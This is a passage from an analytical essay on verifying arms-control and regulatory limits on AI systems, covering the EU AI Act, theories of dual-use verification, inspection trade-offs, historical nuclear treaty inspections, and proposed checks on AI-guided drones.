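The test is wider for AI in products. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that a component also counts if its failure could endanger people, even if the maker never gave it a safety function. Lift doors and lane assistance are examples. Regulators judge the intended purpose partly from manuals and advertising, and a clause forbidding high-risk uses does not help a company whose brochure promotes them. These documents give a regulator some evidence before it inspects the software. A rival state can read them too, but armies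 rarely publish such documents for target-recognition systems.

Neither route covers the driverless lorry in the usual way. The road traffic entry covers traffic management, not vehicles. Motor vehicles, like aircraft, ships' equipment and trains, have their own EU approval laws, and the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. The EU gave machinery similar treatment in 2026, according to *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, a report from SCL, a British society for technology law.

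The Act does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. This user test in reverse reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. A company that sells the same detector to farmers and to an army must still follow the Act in its civilian business. Of the three pairs, the Act therefore separates only the grid pair. Crop monitoring is not on the high-risk list, and military target recognition and both of the air force's programs are outside the law.

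Even the grid company doesn't have to comply yet. The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

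### Distinguishability and integration

A state that wants to know whether a rival is complying with an agreement also has to tell permitted uses from prohibited ones, but without a regulator's access. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, try to explain why states have managed this for some technologies and not for others. Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, including missiles and nuclear reactors, which states have successfully limited, so dual use alone cannot explain the difference. They argue that two features of a technology matter most.

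Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical properties, whether military and civilian versions develop along different paths, how each is deployed, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish because it has heavy guns and armour, comes from a specialised shipyard, and would be hard to make out of a merchant ship. A military drone can be harder to distinguish because it may be a commercial drone with a few changes.

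Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is high when the technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately. Aircraft score high on both, while nuclear technology scores low on both because it is expensive and has few uses besides generating power and making bombs.

If a technology has low distinguishability, inspectors have to look closely to detect a violation. If it has high integration, a close look also reveals secrets about weapons and industries that the agreement does not cover. This is an instance of the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described in earlier work. The table shows the four combinations of the two features.

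| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Modest prospects, with secrecy as the main problem: warships, combat aircraft, tanks |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects, with detection as the main problem: nuclear and chemical technology | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

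Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". It is the worst combination because solving one problem makes the other worse. Warships are visible from a distance, so states can monitor them without sending inspectors into shipyards. Nuclear plants need inspectors, but an inspector at a reactor learns little about the army. With drones, states would need inspectors and would also have the most to lose by admitting them.

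They tested the theory on 24 technologies, meant to include every kind of weapon and weapon platform that states have used since the industrial revolution. Some changed category over time, which makes 29 cases. Two had the best combination, sixteen were like warships, six were like nuclear technology and five were in the dead zone. For each case, they scored both features as low or high and looked at whether states had agreed on limits and how those states planned to check compliance.

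Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence comes from rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so Washington asked to inspect both missile and space sites, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in hardened silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known pads. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on their first limits in the SALT I talks. Satellite photography had also improved, and the agreement is usually explained that way, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the clearer picture to differences between the rockets.

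In space technology, by contrast, military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. The first satellites did few jobs and were easy to identify. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and companies depended on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian, but could not find a way for Moscow to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections would risk disclosing too much.

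Inspecting such a technology can require repeated, unannounced visits, as it did in Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production, and Allied inspectors had to check some 7,000 factories, many with machines that could make either guns or civilian goods. One firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery under cover of railway work. Germany put up with the inspections only because it had lost the war.

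The dataset supports the theory less firmly than the count of 29 cases suggests. Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases themselves, and some of their scores are debatable. They count motor vehicles as "strong" support because no treaty has ever limited them, although there is little sign that any state wanted one. They treat the same lack of interest in limiting early rifles as neutral. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because states had such trouble verifying it, even though it is an agreement in the dead zone. Rockets and satellites are better evidence because the same two rivals got different results as the technology changed. But relations between Washington and Moscow were changing too, and Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

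### Where the three applications fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI in general to fall into the dead zone, because the evidence of its purpose will be hidden in the code. The target recogniser fits this description well. Its camera, chip and model can be the same as a farm drone's, and an army can convert one into the other by copying a file. An observer may see that a drone carries explosives, but not whether a pilot or the software chooses the target. Integration is high because an army may use the same recogniser on many weapons. An inspector who tested it would learn what it fails to recognise, and so how to hide from all those weapons.

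The scheme needs some adapting for the control room, where the distinction is between software that advises operators and software that issues commands, rather than between civilian and military use. A foreign observer cannot see the difference. An inspector in the room could check whether the software has permission to operate breakers, but an engineer could grant that permission minutes after the inspector leaves. Integration is high because the grid supplies factories, hospitals and military bases, and someone who knows how the switching works also knows something about how to cause a blackout. For a rival, the control room therefore falls in the dead zone too. A domestic regulator also has to look inside the software, but it can demand access and has its own reasons to keep what it finds secret.

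Some rules on driverless lorries are easier to verify than others. Vaynman and Volpe put motor vehicles in the dead zone because fighters have often mounted machine guns on ordinary pickup trucks, which look like any other truck once the gun is removed. Similarly, an army could use a haulier's driving software to run its supply convoys, and a rival would struggle to verify a ban on this. But if a transport regulator allows lorries to drive themselves only on listed motorways, a roadside camera can record one on the wrong road.

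A frontier cluster is easy to find but not always easy to classify. Vaynman and Volpe excluded computers from their dataset because a computer is not a weapon. But when they quickly coded the technologies they had excluded, they gave high-performance computers the same scores as drones. Those scores seem right for a ban on training military models, since a cluster training one looks much like a cluster training a chatbot. A limit on the size of training runs, however, applies whatever their purpose, and a run's size shows in its chips, power use and heat. This makes prohibited uses of the cluster distinguishable from permitted ones, so the main remaining problem is secrecy, which monitoring hardware might solve.

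### Searching 100,000 deployments

The difficulty of telling sensitive uses from ordinary ones becomes a much bigger problem when there are many systems to check. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100,000 drones, control systems and vehicles running AI under some rule, and 100 of them break it. Inspectors have a screening test that flags 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of compliant systems. This test is probably better than any that exists for telling a targeting model from a farming one.

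The test flags 95 of the 100 violations. It also wrongly flags 1,998 of the other 99,900 systems, or 2 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 2,093 flagged systems are real violations, so inspectors have to follow up about 22 flags to find one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

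For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. It would be easier to add a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first. If inspectors applied it to the 2,093 flagged systems, about 90 violations and 40 false alarms would remain. But two tests are seldom independent. If one test flags a farm drone because it tracks vehicles, the other probably will too.

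Large clusters are much easier to check. Suppose one of 40 clusters is breaking the rule. With the same test, inspectors can expect slightly less than one false alarm, and more than half of the flags will be real. They hardly need the test, because they could visit all 40.

A domestic regulator could probably cope with the 2,093 flags. If each took two inspectors one day, the work would occupy about 20 inspectors for a year, and the regulator could clear many by letter. Between rival states, however, every follow-up is a request to examine something the other side would rather keep private, and 21 out of 22 requests would be groundless. The inspected state would soon suspect that the real purpose was spying.

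### Rules about features that inspectors can see

States and regulators can, however, choose rules to suit what inspectors can observe. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of warships, which foreign governments could estimate without inspections. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, has since 1987 restricted drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. This rule applies regardless of what software a drone runs or whether its owner means to use it as a weapon.

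The drawback is that the rule covers some ordinary systems and misses some sensitive ones. A large unarmed drone for disaster relief counts under the export limits, while a small armed one does not. The limits also become outdated. As smaller drones spread, the share of drone systems that the regime covered fell to only 7 per cent in 2012, according to Vaynman and Volpe. Compute thresholds have the same weakness.

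For the target recogniser, the closest rule whose violations would be visible might be a ban on all explosive drones within 20 kilometres of a border. Patrols and radar could help to check it, but it would also ban drones flown by people, so armies would give up much more than autonomy and be less likely to agree. In the control room, a regulator could require that no cable or network link connects the advisory software to the breakers. An inspector can trace the wiring, but the company loses automatic switching when a fault spreads faster than an engineer can react. A rule that keeps driverless lorries to listed motorways is easy to check, but somebody has to drive the last few miles to the warehouse.

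States can also regulate conduct instead of equipment. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production, and use on a battlefield is much harder to hide than a stockpile. Vaynman and Volpe suggest this approach for AI because it needs less access to the technology. They accept its main drawback, that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

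## Why inspection can expose secrets

Enforcing a rule on what a device contains involves a transparency-security trade-off, because inspectors who look inside may learn more than whether the device complies. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

Coe and Vaynman start from the fact that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although two rivals could in principle negotiate whatever outcome their arms race would produce and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. They find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect. They set out to explain why states so often refuse.

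### How much access a deal needs, and how much it can bear

A state will keep to a limit only if the other side would probably catch it cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to meet it. When they aren't, the state has to admit inspectors, whose findings may help their own government in a war. If the findings help enough, that government will do better by attacking, or by arming against the weaknesses it has found, than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is that access stay below the level at which this happens. A deal with inspections is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements.

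They turn this into a model with two states. State B could arm in secret, and state A wants to prevent it. In each period A proposes a division of whatever the two are disputing, and B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to spend an amount k on a secret weapons programme. The programme succeeds in that period with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted monitors. B keeps to the deal only if

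δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states jointly save by avoiding a conflict, and therefore the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment for cheating, and δ, which is just below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward B risks losing multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

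Suppose, for illustration, that the dispute is worth 100 over time and δ is 0.99. A conflict now would leave A with 60 and B with 30, so S is 10. The new weapon would raise B's share to 80, so G is 50, and each period's work on it costs 1. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, A must be able to detect at least a third of attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, A must detect at least 87 per cent. The security requirement also becomes stricter. In the first case, the deal fails if inspections raise A's payoff from a conflict from 60 to more than about 66. In the second, the limit is 61, because B has more to gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

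When a state can arm faster, inspectors need more access, and less harm from that access is enough to make a deal collapse. This makes rules on drone software harder to sustain, because an army can copy software quickly.

If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. This result depends on inspectors being able to see everything once B lets them in. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring costs little and raises no false alarms. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much, but a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain. The assumption about false alarms is reasonable for battleships, but much less so for the 100,000 AI systems in the earlier example, where inspectors wrongly flagged about 2,000.

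### Palaces, empty cupboards and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. Saddam also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which the United States took as a sign of guilt.

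The recordings are good evidence that Iraq's fear was real. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. This is harder to establish because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied Washington.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of battleships, whereas limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. An army whose target recogniser works badly may likewise have as much reason to keep inspectors out as one whose recogniser works well, because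 inspection could reveal the weakness.

The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that the trade-off between inspection and secrecy can ease, partly through technology and partly because governments reconsider how much their secrets matter. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile facilities, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. Later in the decade, it proposed intrusive inspections at a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

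Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the problem arises in the largest arms races, but it doesn't show that the problem caused all of that spending.

A comparison of two nuclear bans applies well to AI. A ban on producing the material for bombs requires inspections at a few large, slow plants. A ban on making that material into bombs might require inspections at many military bases, because the work is small, quick and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives. Those inspections would be more intrusive, in places with more secrets. A frontier training run is like producing the material, while loading a target recogniser onto a drone is like making the bomb.

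### What the three systems would give away

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that inspecting military AI could reveal a weapon's vulnerabilities to a competitor. An enemy with a copy of the model a drone uses to recognise targets could test thousands of camouflage patterns against it on a computer and paint its tanks in the one that worked best. Even the list of training pictures would be useful, because it would show which vehicles the model was never trained on. The army could retrain the model after a leak, but it would have to know about the leak and update every drone. Inspectors would also have to know where the drones were, and Harack and colleagues note that armies are reluctant to reveal the location of important equipment because an attacker could use the information.

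The control room's switching software contains a description of the grid, including which lines run close to their limits and which breakers, if opened together, would overload the remaining lines. The grid company can replace the software after a leak, but building new lines would take years, so an attacker could use the information for much longer than they could use a stolen recogniser.

The secrets of a driverless lorry are mainly commercial. A competitor that obtained the driving software, or the record of rare situations used to train it, could save years of road testing. The maker would lose sales, but the roads would be no more dangerous unless the thief used the information to attack the lorries.

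Disclosure does less damage when a regulator inspects a civil system under domestic law, because access does not improve the regulator's prospects in a conflict. In the model, this largely removes the security requirement. A legislature can make it a crime for officials to pass on what they learn, and a court can order compensation for lost sales. Compensation is not possible when an army loses a battle because the enemy knew how its drones worked.

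The grid is a partial exception, because a foreign intelligence service could steal the regulator's files. A regulator can reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company without taking copies. Harack and colleagues suggest that methods good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies would probably protect company secrets too. But methods that reassure a company would not necessarily reassure an army, which would need more than the promise of confidentiality that satisfies a lorry maker.

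### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismic readings did not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses the dispute as a warning for AI, writing that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept rather than technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and later that year they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty instead of a complete ban.

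Opponents of a complete ban could also point to a real way of cheating, which was to explode a bomb in an underground cavity large enough to weaken the seismic signal. How easily a state could do this in secret depended on assumptions about geology, digging and other traces, and opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects similar arguments about AI.

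Daley's main claim is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves the other side with more doubt about its compliance. Sceptics there cite that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis can speed up this cycle. Software that detects a forbidden training run in a data centre's records might also reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A rival can also keep the records and analyse them again with better software in ten years. A state that foresees this may refuse to hand over records that look harmless today, so better monitoring can make an agreement less likely.

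Daley proposes "filterability" as the remedy. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. It is not enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they should not have seen. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that this could work for frontier computing against a hostile state. Filterability also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the permitted data with other information they have.

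### From training runs to drones

Daley uses the example of an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, but two parts of the argument apply more strongly to small military systems.

Filtering is much harder for a target recogniser because the evidence of compliance is largely the same information as the secret. The training agreement depends on the number of operations, which a meter might report without revealing the model. But a rule that a drone must not attack people depends on how its recogniser responds to pictures of people, and testing this also reveals when the recogniser fails.

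Sceptics would also have an easier case than they did with nuclear testing, because they would not have to exaggerate how easy it is to cheat. A state can evade a rule on drone software by loading a different program after the inspectors leave, whereas hiding a nuclear test meant digging an enormous cavity without anyone noticing.

The argument about analysis over time is weaker for drones, because a single inspection produces only a few readings, while constant monitoring of a data centre produces years of records. Armies also lose drones in battle, and the enemy can take the wrecks apart. Harack and colleagues observe that an inspection does not reduce security if a rival can already discover everything it would reveal. That may be nearly the case for older drone models that the enemy regularly captures, though an army will still want to protect its next model. Some secrets also lose value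 with age, so an army might release records of an attack after a delay.

Daley concedes that a state expecting a lasting lead in frontier AI has little reason to give its rival early warning. Drone software is cheap and spreads quickly, so a lasting monopoly is less likely, and states may find an agreement on small drones more attractive. But a shared interest in limits does not help the two sides separate the evidence inspectors need from the secrets each side wants to protect, and overall this problem looks harder for drones than for training runs.

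### Counting warheads through the canister

Arms controllers have solved a version of this problem. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and the Americans worried that some canisters might contain an SS-20. Opening every canister would have shown them a great deal about the SS-25, which the treaty permitted.

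The two sides agreed to measure neutrons, particles that escape from a warhead and pass through the canister wall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base and took reference readings, which their Soviet escorts confirmed. On later visits to former SS-20 bases, they measured each canister from the outside while both sides recorded the data. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the reference, the missile passed. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for opening, regardless of the readings.

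This came close to filterability. The detector could distinguish one warhead from three without showing how either was built, and both sides had the same data. START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, gave the inspected side more protection. Under the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, inspectors had to hand over a sample of nearly every item of equipment for purchase or examination before they first used it, which let the inspected side look for hidden functions.

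Physicists have since proposed a way to compare warheads that would reveal even less. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers use to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 400 neutrons through to a certain detector. The warhead's owner secretly starts that detector's count at 600, and sets every other detector so that a genuine warhead would bring its count to about 1,000 too. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees only counts of about 1,000 and learns nothing about the design, but a fake gives uneven counts.

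The owner could cheat by choosing starting numbers that suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead known to be genuine. A false set has an even chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where the mismatch would reveal the cheating. A cheat would get through five such rounds only about once in 32 attempts.

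### Why software has no neutron count

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as neutron readings, that trained experts can check against objective standards. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say that no comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

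Fujimoto and Benz focus mainly on large models that advise commanders. A small recogniser is easier to test because it outputs only a label and a position. But the army still has to keep the test results secret.

Comparing two copies of a program is simpler than comparing warheads, because an inspector can check that their cryptographic hashes match without reading either copy. But the warhead method starts from an object that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile. For a drone, somebody first has to establish that the reference program obeys the rule, which requires the examination the army wanted to avoid. Lamberth and Scharre hope that future methods could verify how software behaves without revealing private information, though the two sides would still have to agree on which behaviour to test.

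A neutral inspector might offer a way around the trade-off, as Coe and Vaynman suggest. The inspector would see everything but report only whether the state had complied. Both sides would have to believe that the inspector was honest and that the other side had not infiltrated it, and the history of the Iraq inspections makes the second hard to believe.

Fujimoto and Benz also propose studying limits on the computing power used for military AI. They hypothesise that computing power is more closely related to risk there than in AI generally. The small models used in Ukraine suggest that this hypothesis is wrong for target recognition. A closer equivalent of the neutron reading would be a check for a physical gap between a drone's recogniser and its weapon release, which an inspector could confirm with an electrical meter without seeing any code. But if both functions run on the same chip,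 there is no gap to measure, and the permitted and forbidden versions differ only in software.

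## Checking what a device contains and can do

Inspectors could make several checks on a drone, including measuring the gap between a recogniser and a weapon release. Harack and colleagues describe the others in their survey of what states could prove to one another about mobile devices that run AI. They use weapons as their example because secrecy causes the most trouble there, and they say they have probably missed easier methods that would suit civil devices.

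### The life of a device

Harack and colleagues divide the life of such a device into three stages: developing and testing a model, installing it in the hardware (which they call pairing), and activating the device in the field. For a target recogniser, a software company might handle the first stage, a drone factory the second and an army unit the third.

| Stage | What an inspector could check | What the check leaves open |
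|---|---|---|
| Development | How the recogniser responds to test pictures | Whether the army installs this recogniser or another |
| Pairing | The wiring, the chip and the model on it | Whether somebody changes them later |
| Activation | Records of the flight, or the wreckage | The attack has already happened |

Pairing is the most useful stage for an inspector, because the model and the hardware are in one place and the army has not yet sent the drones to its units. At this point, an army might try to prove that the AI cannot access functions such as firing, that the hardware is too weak for full autonomy, or that the model on the drone is an approved one.

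### Keeping the AI away from the trigger

To prove that the AI cannot fire the weapon, the army shows the drone's hardware design to the other side's agent, who may be a neutral expert. The agent looks for any path from the AI to the firing circuit, then examines a real drone to confirm that it matches the design. The agent must then repeat the check in some form for every drone of that type.

Mittelsteadt proposed a way to limit what the agent sees. Many experts had assumed that an inspector would need to read all of a drone's software, since any unread part might hide a program that fires the weapon. Mittelsteadt's answer is that a drone consists of subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapon release, and only some of them matter to the rule. The owner opens these as "verification zones" and keeps the rest closed as "quarantine zones". The inspection then has four steps:

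1. The two states agree which functions AI must not control, in this case the release of the weapon.
2. The owner puts the weapon release in a verification zone and keeps secret technology out of that zone.
3. The inspector examines the zone and confirms that it contains no AI.
4. The inspector traces every route by which an instruction can enter the zone. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, so the drone fails if a command to fire could come from one. It passes if such commands can come only from a human, through subsystems that are also open to inspection.

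The owner can separate the zones physically by leaving out the wire between them, or can add a "checkpoint", a short program that every instruction must pass through. A checkpoint could let the navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but block any command to fire. An inspector could probably understand a program this short, though nobody can read a neural network that way.

Mittelsteadt concedes that existing weapons may be impossible to divide into zones because their subsystems are too closely connected, so armies might have to wait for new designs. Checkpoints could also slow a weapon down, and opening part of its software could help hackers. Harack and colleagues, writing four years later, think it is technically possible to prove that an AI cannot reach a function. But they doubt that states would accept the inspections, because of what an inspector might learn about the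 weapon.

Many drones now in use raise another difficulty, because they have no weapon release. They attack by steering into the target with a warhead on board. Kyiv Post describes a Ukrainian module that takes over the steering when jamming cuts the radio link, and homes in on a stationary target from up to 500 metres away. To keep AI from attacking with such a drone, the verification zone would have to include the flight controls. The two sides could instead isolate the circuit that arms the warhead. But if a pilot arms the warhead ten minutes before the software picks a target, the pilot has approved an attack without knowing what the drone will hit.

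Inspectors would also struggle with the number of drones. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet attack drones in three months of 2026, or about 110 a day, most of them with AI guidance, according to a defence source quoted by Janes. Inspectors could check a sample instead. If the army had rewired 5 per cent of its drones, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one rewired drone. But the sample has to come from the whole stock, including any drones the army has not declared, and it can't reveal rewiring done after the inspection. Harack and colleagues suggest that another inspection, a whistleblower, spying or a captured drone might reveal such changes.

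### Hardware too weak for autonomy

An army could avoid questions about software by showing that its drones' hardware cannot run the programs needed for full autonomy. The inspector would measure the processor, the memory, the speed of the connections between the two, and the power supply, and confirm that at least one of these is insufficient. The inspector would learn what the computer can do without seeing any code.

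Mittelsteadt's hardware inspection is a simpler version of this check. The inspector looks for AI chips, which perform many multiplications in parallel, and checks which subsystems they are connected to. If the weapon release has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. In 2021 this looked promising, because the consultancy McKinsey expected chips made only for AI to account for 70 per cent of those in AI systems within five years. Mittelsteadt warned that ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly, and might be enough for a small drone. The inspection would therefore work best for deciding which systems need a closer look.

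As late as October 2025, it was still reasonable to think that small onboard computers would limit what drones could do. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) said full autonomy was years away and noted that the neural networks had to run on computers light enough for a drone to carry.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. It carried a Jetson Orin, a compact Nvidia computer that Ukraine also uses, and had no radio antenna. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, operators sent the drone towards the petrol station and its software then chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering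 there. This account comes from Ukrainian officers and the specialists who examined the wreckage.

*Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) reports that a Swedish startup's attack drones use a small model to pick and bomb targets without human input or outside communications. The drones use the Orin Nano, a small computer that is the least powerful in the Orin family.

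The image detector in the earlier calculation needs 3×10^10 operations per picture, or about 10^12 a second for smooth video. Based on Gupta and Reddie's comparison with a data centre chip, the Jetson Orin can perform about 7×10^13 operations a second, some 70 times what the detector needs for smooth video. To stop a drone from running the detector on even one picture a second, a treaty would have to limit the drone's computer to less processing power than a cheap smartphone has.

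CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI usually performs single functions, such as recognising or tracking a target, rather than the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking one. The Zaporizhzhia case was arguably not full autonomy either, since people chose the area, but the software chose what to hit there without further human action, and it chose badly. A weak computer may leave a drone unable to tell a soldier from a shopper, but the drone can still attack. The claim that hardware is too weak is credible only for devices with almost no computing power, such as a drone that follows stored coordinates on a simple autopilot.

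Inspectors who find a more powerful computer still have to work out what it does. In August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) concludes only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. Even if AI is in use, it may not be choosing targets, because the same module can run navigation as well as target recognition. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that use computer vision to navigate, by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures, and to recognise military equipment at the end of the flight.

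The parts are also easy to obtain. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) describes the modules as civilian products. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that Russia can get them through resale markets, although Nvidia does not sell them in Russia. An army that passed an inspection with weak computers could buy stronger ones afterwards.

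### Proving that an approved model is on board

If the drone is powerful enough to run a recogniser, the army can try to prove that the drone runs a permitted one. The army first has to show that the recogniser follows the rule, by testing it without revealing its weaknesses. It then has to show that the same recogniser is on the drone.

Mittelsteadt proposes using cryptographic hashes for this second task. After approving a drone, the inspector hashes its code, or only the code in the verification zones, and keeps the result. If hashing the code at the next inspection gives a different result, somebody has changed it. A device on the drone could also compute the hash from time to time and broadcast it. Mittelsteadt discusses the risk that somebody might break the hash function, which is very unlikely.

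A more serious problem is that the inspector has to trust whatever reads the code. If the drone's own computer does the hashing, the army could program it to run a new recogniser but report the hash of the old one. The inspector could instead read the memory directly with separate equipment, but would have to find all the memory, including any extra memory card, and the army would worry about what else the equipment copied.

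Another of Mittelsteadt's proposals would check a drone's software without reading the code. Electronic circuits give off faint radio waves as they work, known as Van Eck radiation, and the pattern depends on the instructions they are carrying out. Inspectors would attach a sensor to an approved drone and record the patterns that its normal programs produce. The sensor would then compare later emissions with this record and report any unfamiliar pattern, and the inspectors would return to investigate.

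Mittelsteadt cites a study, funded by the American military research agency DARPA, in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But the researchers were looking for intruders, not for changes that the owner wanted to hide. Mittelsteadt also says that ageing chips, nearby power lines, radar jamming and the varied data that AI models process could cause sensor errors. Jamming is common on battlefields, and in a large fleet even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms.

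Emission monitoring might also miss changes to a recogniser. Malicious software adds new instructions, but an army that retrains its recogniser to attack people may change only the numbers in the model. The chip would carry out almost the same sequence of operations, so its pattern of emissions might hardly change. Harack and colleagues mention emission monitoring only in a footnote, as a very speculative idea. They cite no newer test and say it is unclear whether the method would work on weapons, especially if a state was trying to deceive the sensor.

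### The software update problem

An army can pass an inspection and load different software later the same day, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. Changing a drone's hardware takes parts and time and may leave marks, but mechanics can change its software in a few minutes with a cable and restore the approved version before the inspectors return.

Inspectors cannot treat every change as a violation, because armies have good reasons to update their software. An enemy may repaint its tanks or start jamming a new frequency, or a unit may find that the recogniser mistakes ambulances for army lorries. By the second inspection, a drone may have had ten legitimate updates. The inspector would have to repeat the whole approval process for the current version and would still know nothing about the nine versions in between.

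Harack and colleagues consider three ways to solve the problem. All of them rely on the chip to prove or control what it runs.

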